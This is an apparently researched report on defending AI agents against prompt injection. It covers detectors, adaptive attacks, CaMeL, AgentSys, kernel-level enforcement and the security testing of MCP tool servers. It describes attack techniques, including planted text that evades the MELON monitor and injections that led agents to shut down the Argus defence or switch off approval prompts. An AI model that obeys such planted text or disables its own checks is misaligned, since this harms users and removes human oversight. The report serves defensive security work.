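A detector is a separate, often small, model that reads text before the agent does and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Its main practical problem is false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues found planted text on about eight web pages per million. In a million pages, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would block about 1,000 harmless pages, while only about eight pages would contain an injection. Most of those eight would be pranks or notices to crawlers.

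*AutoDojo* (2026) measured this trade-off on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do simulated office tasks while reading planted instructions. Without a defence, a fixed set of attacks succeeded against the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time. A detector called PIGuard reduced that to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. With PIGuard in place, attacks generated for the test still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

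### Attackers who adapt

A defence can score well on a fixed set of attacks because its developers built it with those attacks in mind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. Ten of the 12 dealt with prompt injection, and the other two mainly with users who try to get harmful content out of a model.

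In the researchers' automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed planted text, ran it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write a better version. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The table shows results from the automated search.

| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% |
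| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Second run of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rate had been as low as 1% for the two prompt defences and 2% for Meta SecAlign. The successful texts often presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to finish before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against such texts, because the model is still carrying out that request.

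MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call, MELON treats the call as caused by planted text. Attackers who knew this wrote text that told the model to ignore the planted instructions when it was summarising.

These rates don't predict how often a real attack will work. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search against detectors had access to each detector's confidence score. Someone who plants text in a company's contact form gets far less feedback. The researchers also followed each defence's original test procedure, so a lower rate in the table doesn't establish that a defence is better.

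The contest makes it harder to attribute the results to conditions that favoured attackers, because its participants had limited information and, as a group, still succeeded in every scenario tested. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the attacks people have found on live websites.

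### What model developers report

Newer models resist planted text better, and OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained through self-play to attack other models. In August 2026, direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the other two GPT-5.6 models. A company that looked only at the direct figure would greatly underestimate the risk to an agent that reads email.

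In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides this comparison, a company deciding what to let an agent do needs the absolute rate at which injections succeed against the kind of agent it plans to use.

The attack success rate can vary widely between kinds of agent. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

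If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries. The lower observed figure suggests that some attacks keep failing however often the attacker repeats them, while others succeed quickly. Averages can hide this difference, so a company should also look at results after many attempts.

The user's wording also affects how often attacks succeed. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. A model can more easily recognise an unwanted payment if the user has named the payee and amount.

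### SPELLSMITH and the wording of tool descriptions

In July 2026, Shi and colleagues, who traced the flaw in Markdownify, presented SPELLSMITH, a defence that changes what the model reads about its tools but leaves the server's code unchanged. It uses a tool's name, description and arguments to estimate which arguments could reach a dangerous operation, then rewrites the description to state the risk and list the inputs the model should refuse. Before each call, the model must also reconsider whether the call fits the user's intent and whether its arguments are safe.

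The researchers tested SPELLSMITH with 792 malicious prompts based on real flaws in 45 MCP servers. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Warning in the tool description | Without the second look | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this class of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SPELLSMITH identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

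The second look accounted for most of the reduction. Used without any warning, it lowered the rate from 56.61% to 2.19%. With both measures, at least one attack succeeded in 0.13% of the test cases (one in 792).

A warning about the wrong flaw worked better than an accurate general one. This suggests that the model was partly responding to the alarming tone and becoming more reluctant to use the tool at all. The experiment included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether this happened, and a model that refused every call would have scored perfectly.

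Two other limits matter for companies. The only model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, and a malicious user supplied the prompts directly. TicketOracle showed that a model's response to a hostile chat message does not always predict its response to planted text.

Shi and colleagues argue that SPELLSMITH takes less effort than repairing code and works for many flaws at once. They found that repairs changed about 204 lines on average and left 4 of 41 flaws exploitable. But an address check in the fetching code works for every model and caller, whereas a rewritten description doesn't stop an attacker who calls the server directly. SPELLSMITH seems most useful while a company waits for a patch. In the researchers' sample, patches took 37 days on average, and unpatched flaws had been public for an average of 92 days.

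### CaMeL on one request

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, assumes that planted text will sometimes deceive a model. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

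Suppose the shop's clerk asks the assistant to send the customer on order 4417 the parcel's latest status. The privileged model might write this plan:

```
order  = get_order("4417")
page   = fetch_page(order.tracking_link)
status = quarantined_model("Find the delivery status", page)
send_message(order.customer, status)
```

The privileged model finishes the plan before any tool runs. When the interpreter fetches the order, the delivery note becomes part of the value stored in `order`, and the privileged model never reads it. If the note contains an instruction to open order 4418, the instruction has no effect, because no line of the program opens that order. Instructions on the carrier's page reach only the quarantined model, where they can at most change the value of `status`.

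A fixed plan does not stop every attack, because an attacker can change the data without changing the steps. For example, the customer might have replaced the tracking link with an address on the shop's internal network. The second line would then send a forged request to that address, and the fourth could send the internal page's contents to the customer.

CaMeL deals with this by labelling each value with where it came from and who may read it. When the program computes one value from another, the labels carry over. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call after examining its arguments and their labels. The shop's policy for `fetch_page` could refuse any link from a field that customers can edit unless it leads to a listed carrier. A policy for `send_message` could refuse to send a customer anything that came from a page only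 staff may read.

Someone has to write these policies, and a missing one leaves a gap, so the shop would still need address validation inside the page fetcher. Policies also cannot be used to check whether the delivery status is true. A carrier's page could contain a false status, and a supplier could still praise its own product, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs. In one of their examples, a security team's agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT finds the omission in the plan and reports the needed repair to the privileged model. Because of how it simplifies loops, it can reject some safe plans.

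### What a fixed plan costs

CaMeL can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, because the model has to plan without seeing what the tools return. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on a GPT-5.1 agent that works through shell commands. The agent completed 98.4% of its tasks without a defence and 77.0% with CaMeL.

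CaMeL also stopped only 54.8% of the attacks in that comparison, far fewer than its design suggests. In 15 of the 126 scenarios, the attack was in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts. A fixed plan may also protect a shell agent less well than one with narrower tools, since a single permitted shell command can do a great deal. The researchers compared CaMeL with their own system and had to adapt CaMeL to an unusual kind of agent, so the result may understate how well it works with narrower tools.

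The overhead is higher for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard, because their plans must allow for many possible windows and error messages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that such plans needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as those for AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run in a given execution. With this design, larger commercial models kept up to 57% of their normal performance. An attacker who controls part of the screen can also try to steer the program into one of its existing branches, and fixing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this.

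*Learning to Inject* (2026) argues that such designs give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. This objection is strongest for requests such as "deal with the tickets that came in overnight", because the right actions depend on what outsiders wrote, and weaker for the order-status request, which follows the same few steps every time.

### Plans that cross between agents

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. The researchers planted text in a database of job applicants, and a user then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack.

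The database agent and the central agent both followed their plans. But the central agent then put the summary into a written request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted text and wrote a plan that also included emailing the applicants' details to an outside address.

The researchers' repair sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. Across five models on their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the repair. In a test outside the benchmark, the separate copies also stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack on a database agent in all five trials. An attacker who knows about the gap can still target it, however. The repair reduced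 the number of completed tasks, but less for the most capable models.

### AgentSys and isolated workers

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, try to keep more of an ordinary agent's flexibility. Their starting point is that planted text normally stays in the context, where it can influence the model at every later step. In four-step tasks without defences, planted text succeeded 60.5% of the time when it arrived in the first round and 5.9% when it arrived in the third.

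In AgentSys, the main agent gives each tool call to a temporary worker with its own context. The worker reads the raw result and returns only the fields the main agent needs, in a format that ordinary software checks. For the carrier's page, these fields might be a status and an expected date. A planted instruction can get through a field that accepts any text, but not through a status field limited to five permitted words.

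On AgentDojo, isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%. Adding a component that checks workers' further tool calls and another that cleans suspicious text lowered it to 0.78%. The agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.5% it completed without the defence, perhaps because its context was shorter. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate was 4.25%.

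AgentSys gives a weaker guarantee than CaMeL because the main agent still chooses its next action after seeing the workers' answers. This also lets the agent respond to situations that CaMeL's plan, which the privileged model writes in advance, doesn't cover.

### Enforcement by the operating system

A defence can also sit below the agent, in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to ask the kernel whenever it opens a file or makes a network connection, so a check there applies whatever the model wrote and whichever tool it used. Kashyap and colleagues built such a defence, called Argus, for agents that run on Linux:

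1. Argus records the user's request from the command line or another input that planted text can't reach.
2. It lists the files and network destinations named in the request and what the user asked to do with each. The administrator adds trusted destinations such as a package repository.
3. When the agent tries to send data, change files outside its workspace or delete older files, Argus holds the action and compares it with the list.
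4. If the list doesn't settle the matter, a separate model judges whether the action fits the request.
5. Argus ends the process responsible for a forbidden action, and the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

Argus also tracks sensitive data, so a process that has read a password file can't freely send data, even to a trusted destination. In the Copilot flaw described earlier, planted text led the agent to switch off the host's approval step. A kernel rule would still apply after that, because the agent can't change it through the host's settings.

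The researchers ran 126 attack scenarios five times on each model and counted a scenario as lost if any run succeeded.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Tasks completed without Argus | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

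The 8.1% figure for Opus appears to leave out 15 scenarios in which planted text told the agent to shut down Argus. Opus followed the text in all 15 when Argus was not running. Including them would raise its rate to 19%.

Argus was best at stopping actions that look unusual to an operating system. With GPT-5.1, it stopped every attack that planted a command in documentation, but 80% of the attacks planted in search results succeeded. A search or page request made for an attacker looks much like one made for the user, so the decision often depends on the separate model. That decision can be wrong even though the kernel ensures that a check takes place. With GLM-5.2, Argus also raised an alarm in 27.9% of harmless runs.

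Even less of an agent's activity is visible at the kernel level when the agent works mainly through remote business tools. If the shop's assistant issues a refund, the action appears there as an ordinary connection to the order service. The order service is much better placed to decide whether the refund is allowed.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a stricter design that relies on seL4, a small kernel with machine-checked security proofs, instead of a model's judgement. The agent runs in a compartment on the kernel and gets capabilities only for the functions its task needs. The model can still read about other functions, but the kernel blocks calls to them. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. In the paper's AgentDojo test, the permitted functions come from the benchmark's reference solution for each task. A company would have to work out that list itself,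 and an agent permitted to send messages could still send the wrong message.

### When human approval helps

Users know what they wanted, so they can catch things that no policy covers. Asking the user for approval suits rare actions that are hard to undo, provided the request shows their effect in terms the user understands. According to Blockchain.News, OpenAI's Safe Url feature detects when ChatGPT is about to send conversation data to a third party, shows the user exactly what would be sent, and blocks the transfer unless the user confirms. Most people can recognise their own private information in such a message, but the developer in the Aider case would have had to recognise the address of a cloud metadata service.

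In the experiments for *Learning to Inject*, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification before acting so consistently that it disrupted the AgentDojo benchmark, which is designed for agents that act immediately. The paper suggests that training models to seek confirmation before sensitive actions may be an effective defence. But if the model decides when to ask, an injected prompt can persuade it not to, so the host application should require approval for the most serious actions whatever the model decides.

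Frequent approval prompts weaken this protection. Suppose a developer is asked to approve 200 commands on each of 250 working days, and planted text gets one harmful command into that year's 50,000 prompts. Reading each prompt for 15 seconds would take 50 minutes a day. Most people would soon start approving commands without reading them, or approve whole groups of commands in advance.

A company can avoid much of this by having software allow routine actions and refuse forbidden ones, leaving only uncertain cases to a person. CaMeL takes a similar approach and asks the user when a policy blocks a call. The host should also build the approval prompt from the actual tool call, because planted text may influence the model's explanation too.

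### Can developers fix injection in the model?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete fix, because current language models have no internal boundary between instructions and data. The agency advised companies to design systems that limit the damage, and to reconsider using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

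The major AI laboratories emphasise training more, but they don't promise a complete fix either. OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Google's Gavish takes a similar view. *The Attacker Moves Second* has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The laboratories also add controls outside the model, such as Safe Url and Anthropic's restricted web-fetching tool.

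The disagreement is therefore about how far a company can safely rely on a well-trained model. Training works with any tool, requires no policies and doesn't force the agent to plan blindly. The gap between GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the Argus tests suggests that it can also make a large difference. If attack success rates keep falling, some companies may reasonably decide that a strict design would do more harm, through lost work, than the remaining attacks.

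That argument is sound when a successful attack does little harm, such as spoiling a summary. It is much weaker for actions that affect payments, customer records or production systems, where one success may do serious harm and the attacker can keep trying. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had very low reported attack success rates before anyone attacked them seriously. For these actions, the evidence favours a check in ordinary software.

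Containment still leaves decisions to the model. An agent that investigates late orders for a clerk has to read hundreds of delivery notes and decide which ones matter. Software can stop it from issuing refunds or writing to outsiders, but only the model's resistance to planted text stops a customer from moving their order to the top of the list.

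## Testing tool servers, and what scans have found

Checks in ordinary software can fail. The check in auth-fetch-mcp looked sound, but an unusual spelling of an address got past it. Testers can look for such flaws before attackers do by reading a tool server's code, calling its tools directly, or getting an agent to call them.

### Following an argument through the code

VIPER-MCP, which Sun and colleagues presented in May 2026, combines code reading with attempted attacks. It looks for command injection, SSRF and path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker use a file path to reach files outside a tool's proper folder. On the shop's page fetcher, the test would go like this:

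1. A code-analysis program follows the `url` argument from the tool's handler through the functions that use it. It raises an alert if the value can reach a network request without passing a check that the program recognises.
2. The alert gives a file and a line, but an agent calls a tool by name. A second search finds the function around that line and links it to the page fetcher.
3. A language model writes four versions of a request that should make an agent call the page fetcher with a harmful address.
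4. An agent receives each version while the server runs in an isolated environment. Extra code inside the server records whether the harmful address reaches the function that sends requests.
5. If the agent picked another tool, the model rewords the request. If the agent picked the right tool but altered the address, the model changes only the address. Then the test repeats.

A scanner may need to try an attack several times. In a test of a server called context-sync, the agent kept escaping the special characters in a file path, and the attack had no visible effect until the eighth round.

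Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 public code repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. They counted a flaw only if the agent called the intended tool, the attacker's value reached the dangerous function and the result was visible. By publication, 67 CVE numbers had been assigned. The paper's list has 66 entries, of which 34 are command injection, 23 path traversal and 9 involve SSRF.

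The best-known project on the list is bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer and has about 11,000 stars on GitHub. It offers 16 tools inside a container, one of which writes a file to a path that the caller chooses. The tool's description gave no sign of a flaw, but its handler pasted that path into a shell command run as the container's administrator. A crafted path therefore let an attacker run any command with the same rights.

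VIPER-MCP's code analysis raises no alert when a value passes a recognised check, so a faulty check, like the one in auth-fetch-mcp, could hide a flaw. The tool doesn't look for missing logins or authorisation mistakes, including BOLA. The published attack prompts are direct requests to the agent, so the confirmations are weaker evidence that planted text could exploit the same flaws.

### How many flaws the scanners miss

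Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 in which two experts had found no exploitable flaw of this type.

| Scanner | Sound servers wrongly flagged | Vulnerable servers missed |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 (43.1%) | 83 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 32 (24.6%) | 95 (73.1%) |

Cisco's scanner relied largely on servers' tool descriptions, so it flagged tools that were powerful but not vulnerable and missed flaws visible only in the code. MCPSafetyScanner called the tools without code analysis to guide the calls, so it often failed to reach the vulnerable handler.

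The comparison favours VIPER-MCP because the tool itself had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The other 63 came from public CVE records. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to kinds of flaw that VIPER-MCP doesn't look for, such as SQL injection, so all ten were probably among those 63. If so, it missed about 16% of the independently discovered flaws. The researchers also kept only public cases that they could run in their test environment, so neither figure covers servers that fail to start there.

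The choice of model can make such a test useless. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and scoring the attack prompts, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, depending on which model acted as the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing and scoring the prompts, it triggered flaws in two at most, because the model refused to write them. A company that gets a clean report should therefore plant a flaw and check that the scanner finds it. The full test took about 15 minutes per server on average, so repeating it after each release is practical.

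### Testing live servers from outside

Padilla tested servers on the public internet with a program called Corvus, without using their source code, because code in a repository may never run and a deployed server may have settings that the repository doesn't show. A companion program gathered likely addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, code-hosting sites and MCP directories, and sent each address MCP's opening message. Four rounds in July 2026 confirmed 640 live servers.

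Corvus tested 414 of the servers. The rest rejected its messages, gave malformed replies or had gone offline. Of its 34 test modules, 13 examine what a server declares about itself and 21 interact with it. The modules flagged 38 servers for command injection and 29 for SSRF, though Padilla describes such module counts as estimates. Padilla reviewed the stronger signals by hand and filed 68 flaws as security advisories, 19 of which were public when the paper appeared.

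The paper's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but some of these used API keys or fixed tokens instead, so not all of them were open to anyone. In the third round, Padilla counted the servers that offered tools without any credential and found 106 of 464, or 23%.

All these counts are snapshots. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. A vulnerable server that disappears may come back at another address with the same flaw.

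### What a slow reply proves

One published SSRF case involves epwforge, a document-processing server with a tool that fetched any address. When Padilla gave the tool the address of AWS's metadata service, the reply took 11.9 seconds, while a comparison request took 0.3 seconds. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the metadata service and, by implication, that an attacker could get cloud credentials.

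The delay suggests only that the server tried to connect, since a check that rejected the address would normally have returned at once. But the metadata service is local to the machine and usually replies within milliseconds, so 11.9 seconds looks more like a connection attempt that got no response. That would happen if a firewall silently dropped the request, or if there was no metadata service at that address. A busy server can also be slow for unrelated reasons. And if the machine required version 2 of the service, the request would not have returned credentials even if it had reached the service.

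The paper is also unclear about the comparison request. It describes it in two places as a request to an unroutable address, and elsewhere as a benign request. A request to an unroutable address can fail instantly, so the 0.3 seconds may be the time of a quick failure rather than a normal fetch.

Padilla responsibly retrieved nothing from the metadata service, so the claim about credentials remains unproven. The check was probably missing, since the fix limited the tool to approved domains.

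The usual test for blind SSRF would give better evidence, because a request that arrives at the tester's own machine proves that the server connects where the caller chooses. It doesn't show that the tool can reach anything internal. To test that, the server's owner can put a harmless page containing a random string on the internal network and ask the tool to fetch it. If the string comes back, or the request appears in the page's log, the tool reached the page, and the tester doesn't have to infer this from a delay. Where timing is the only signal, the tester should repeat the requests in random order and include a public page, a closed port and an address that never answers.

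### Whose permission a live test needs

Placing a page on the internal network requires the owner's cooperation. Padilla's paper describes no prior consent from the owners of the 414 servers, but it does describe precautions. Padilla limited simultaneous connections, left out denial-of-service tests, kept no data and gave maintainers 90 days before publishing.

These precautions reduce the harm but don't give the tester permission. A server may lack a login by mistake, and computer-misuse laws may apply to someone who uses it anyway. Calling a stranger's tool is also riskier than opening a stranger's web page, because the caller can't be sure what the tool will do. Corvus sent its injection tests to each tool a server exposed, and some of those tools might have sent messages or changed records. In one database test, a server sent back far more documents than it should have, though Padilla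 didn't read or keep them.

A company that tests its own tool servers needs agreement from whoever owns each server and the data behind it. If the test also involves a hosting provider or outside supplier, their rules apply too. The agreement should list the permitted addresses, accounts, tools and times, and name someone who can stop the test. Tests that might change records should run on a copy of the system with invented data.

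### Testing for BOLA with two accounts

A scan with a single account would not reveal that Ana can read Ben's order, because both the request and the reply look normal. The tester needs a second account to know whose order it is.

*AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool that automates this. The motivating case was McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform. In 2025 two researchers logged in to a disused test account whose user name and password were both 123456. They found a function that returned the chat transcript and contact details of any applicant whose number they entered, and the numbers were sequential. This potentially exposed about 64 million records, although the platform's vendor says the researchers viewed only a handful.

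To test the shop's order service, AuthProbe would need accounts for both Ana and Ben that the tester controls:

1. It reads the service's OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of its functions, and finds one that lists orders and one that returns a single order.
2. It lists the orders as Ana and then as Ben, and records which identifiers each account receives.
3. It fetches every order with its owner's account.
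4. It requests each of Ben's orders with Ana's account, and each of Ana's with Ben's.

If account a requests another person's object o and receives the reply r, AuthProbe reports a leak when

ok(r) ∧ obj(r) ∧ id(r) = id(o).

In words, the reply has a success status and contains an object with the identifier that AuthProbe requested. Checking the identifier prevents a false alarm when a service refuses a request but sends its error message with a success status. With two accounts that own m orders each, steps 3 and 4 take 4m requests, so a small sample is quick to test. AuthProbe can also block a software release if it finds a leak.

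Barach tried AuthProbe on a deliberately vulnerable recruitment service with three applications per account. AuthProbe found all six possible cross-account reads and also reached someone else's record by counting up from a known number. It found nothing on a corrected version. Barach wrote both versions, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would find flaws in real services.

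One weakness of the method is that it relies on the service's own lists to determine who owns what. If a faulty service showed Ana everyone's orders, AuthProbe would treat them all as hers and report no leak. Testers can avoid this by creating the orders themselves and recording the owner of each. The formula also compares only identifiers, even though AuthProbe has fetched the owner's copy. This would cause a false alarm if a service deliberately showed strangers an order's number and nothing else. Comparing the full contents would prevent that.

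AuthProbe tests only read access, so it would miss many of the cases that Kaur collected. Testers should also try to cancel Ben's order as Ana, using an order created for the test.

Testers also have to run the same test at an agent's tool server, because a tool with a service account may return orders that the order service would refuse to give Ana. They can call the tool directly, once in Ana's session and once in Ben's. This bypasses the model, so a refusal by the model can't hide a missing check.

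### Why the surveys disagree

Published estimates of the share of MCP servers that are vulnerable or risky range from a fraction of 1% to almost all. One of the most repeated comes from BlueRock, the company that disclosed the MarkItDown flaw. BlueRock scanned over 7,000 publicly exposed servers and found 36.7% "potentially vulnerable" to SSRF, according to the blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026).

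Others often drop the word "potentially" when they repeat the figure. The same blog post later drops it too, referring to more than 2,500 vulnerable servers. CloudSEK, a security company, writes that BlueRock found 36.7% vulnerable, and a Bishop Fox heading refers to systemic SSRF across 2,500 servers. The blog post doesn't explain how BlueRock tested the servers. Petri describes their shared behaviour as "unbounded network fetch", which suggests that BlueRock counted servers that would fetch any address, whether or not a request could reach anything internal.

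Trend Micro's figure of 4.1% measures something different. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used language models to search more than 19,000 repositories for many kinds of flaws, then checked some of the results by hand.

| Stage | Suspected flaws |
|---|---|
| A Gemini-based agent searches the code | 17,558 |
| The same model removes obvious errors | Just over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
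| A Claude-based agent checks the sample | 438 |
| The researchers confirm by hand | 93 |

The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1% of the 2,287 suspected flaws in the sample. Oliveira and Fiser multiply that percentage by 19,000 repositories to estimate that about 770 are vulnerable, but it is a share of suspected flaws, not of repositories. Multiplying it by the 15,000 suspected flaws from which they drew the sample gives about 610 flaws, or about three for every hundred repositories. The share of repositories affected would be lower because some contain several flaws; the 93 confirmed flaws came from 68 repositories.

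The corrected number, 610, could still be too low, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 suspected flaws that the Claude-based agent rejected. Oliveira and Fiser allow that the agent may have wrongly rejected 40% of the real flaws, which would raise the number to about 1,000.

VIPER-MCP's 106 confirmed flaws equal 0.27% of the repositories it examined. Side by side, the figures differ in almost everything except the protocol.

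| Survey | What the percentage counts | Out of | Evidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueRock | Servers potentially vulnerable to SSRF | More than 7,000 public servers | Probably a willingness to fetch any address | 36.7% |
| Padilla | Servers flagged for SSRF | 414 live servers | A signal such as a slow reply | 7.0% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Exploitable flaws of many kinds | 2,287 suspected flaws | Agreement between a model and a human reviewer | 4.1% |
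| Sun and colleagues | New flaws of three kinds | 39,884 repositories | A visible effect, caused through an agent | 0.27% |

The gap is even wider for SSRF alone. If SSRF makes up the same share of all 106 flaws as it does of the published list, VIPER-MCP confirmed about 14 SSRF cases, or 0.04% of repositories, and BlueRock's percentage is roughly a thousand times higher.

Much of that gap arises because the surveys would count the same server differently. Suppose a page fetcher runs on a developer's laptop and doesn't check addresses. A survey that looks for unrestricted fetching in code would count it. Sun and colleagues would count it only if they could start the server, an agent passed on a harmful address, and the effect was visible. Oliveira and Fiser might exclude it, since they dismissed some flaws in local servers, reasoning that an attacker who could call the server directly would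 already pose a bigger problem. Padilla would miss it because it has no public address.

The figures also differ because the scans covered different sets of servers. A collection of repositories includes abandoned experiments and servers with no network tool, which lowers the percentage. Padilla could test only servers that accepted requests from anyone, which probably raises it. VIPER-MCP's total is best read as a minimum, because it excludes flaws that were already public and any in servers that it couldn't run.

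*Agent Smith in Action* (2026) examines 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and classifies suspected flaws as unconfirmed if a missing component prevents the test. This is more transparent than reporting only confirmed flaws, which makes servers that won't run look the same as safe ones.

The reported number of vulnerabilities can depend on the unit counted. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*, reports on 253 verified flaws that affected 343 tools on 118 servers, and any of the three numbers could be the headline figure. Counts of CVE records also vary. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 records, many of which used "MCP" to mean something else, and kept 24 as of February 2026. CloudSEK counts more than 30 from January and February alone.

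### Tools that fetch anything by design

Tools that are meant to do something dangerous are the hardest to classify. Sun and colleagues exclude command-running tools from their count, yet their list of SSRF flaws includes a server named url-download-mcp, which presumably exists to download from any address it receives. The two decisions are compatible if "any address" means any public address, because a request to the internal network would then go beyond the tool's purpose. But a developer who uses such a tool to open a test site on their own laptop would consider local requests part of its purpose.

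Findings are easier to classify when a server has a stated limit. The flaw that OffSeq lists in mcp-fetch-server is clearly a mistake, because the server's own address checks failed. Without such a limit, the classification depends on where people run the tool. Microsoft made this argument in defence of MarkItDown, in which OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* reports a high-severity flaw. Oliveira and Fiser used similar reasoning for databases, dismissing some SQL injection findings because the server already openly let callers make the same changes.

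Surveys that count capabilities rather than mistakes report the largest percentages. CloudSEK cites an analysis of 2,614 MCP implementations in which 82% used file operations "prone to path traversal", a group that could include any program that opens files. A July 2026 study, *Rethinking MCP Security*, found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, and it judged those ratings unreliable. In *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, Schipper (2026) contrasts this with his own scanner, which put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. He attributes the difference to what each scanner's scores are supposed to show, and warns that readers can rarely tell from a score whether anyone read the source code.

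A count of programming mistakes can reasonably exclude intended behaviour, but a company also has to know what an attacker could do with a tool that works as intended. An inventory of tool servers can record mistakes and possible misuse separately. For the shop's page fetcher, one entry would record whether the tool keeps to its own limits, and another whether it brought back the test page from the internal network. If it brought back the page, the shop has to fix the tool or move it to an isolated machine, even if its developers intended it to open any address.

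## Testing the whole path with planted content

Calling the page fetcher directly can show that it opens internal pages, but not whether a customer could make the assistant open one by writing in a delivery note. To find out, a tester has to put text where an outsider could, let the agent work as usual, and record how far the text gets. The test needs the same written permission as a test of a tool server and should run in a copy of the production system.

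The copy needs the same model, system prompt, tools, permissions and egress rules as production. Its records should be invented, its credentials should work only in the copy, and its mail and payments should go to test accounts. If the copy's network is more open than production's, the tester will report attacks that production would block, and if it is stricter, the tester will miss attacks that would work in production.

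### Mapping the agent and placing decoys

The tester starts with a list of everything the agent reads and who can write there. A second list covers the tools, with the credential each one uses and the records and networks it can reach. Wherever a tool can reach something that an outsider shouldn't, the tester adds a decoy, a harmless stand-in that records any contact. For the shop's assistant, the second list might look like this:

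| Tool | Credential | Reach | What the tester adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Service account | Every order | A decoy order for an invented customer |
| Page fetcher | None | The internet, and the office network unless a rule blocks it | A decoy page inside the network and a listener outside it |
| Messages | The shop's mail account | Any address | A mailbox that the tester controls |

This test can reuse the decoy page from the direct test of the page fetcher, with its random string and request log. The decoy order has a different random string in its address field. The listener is a server outside the company that records every request it receives.

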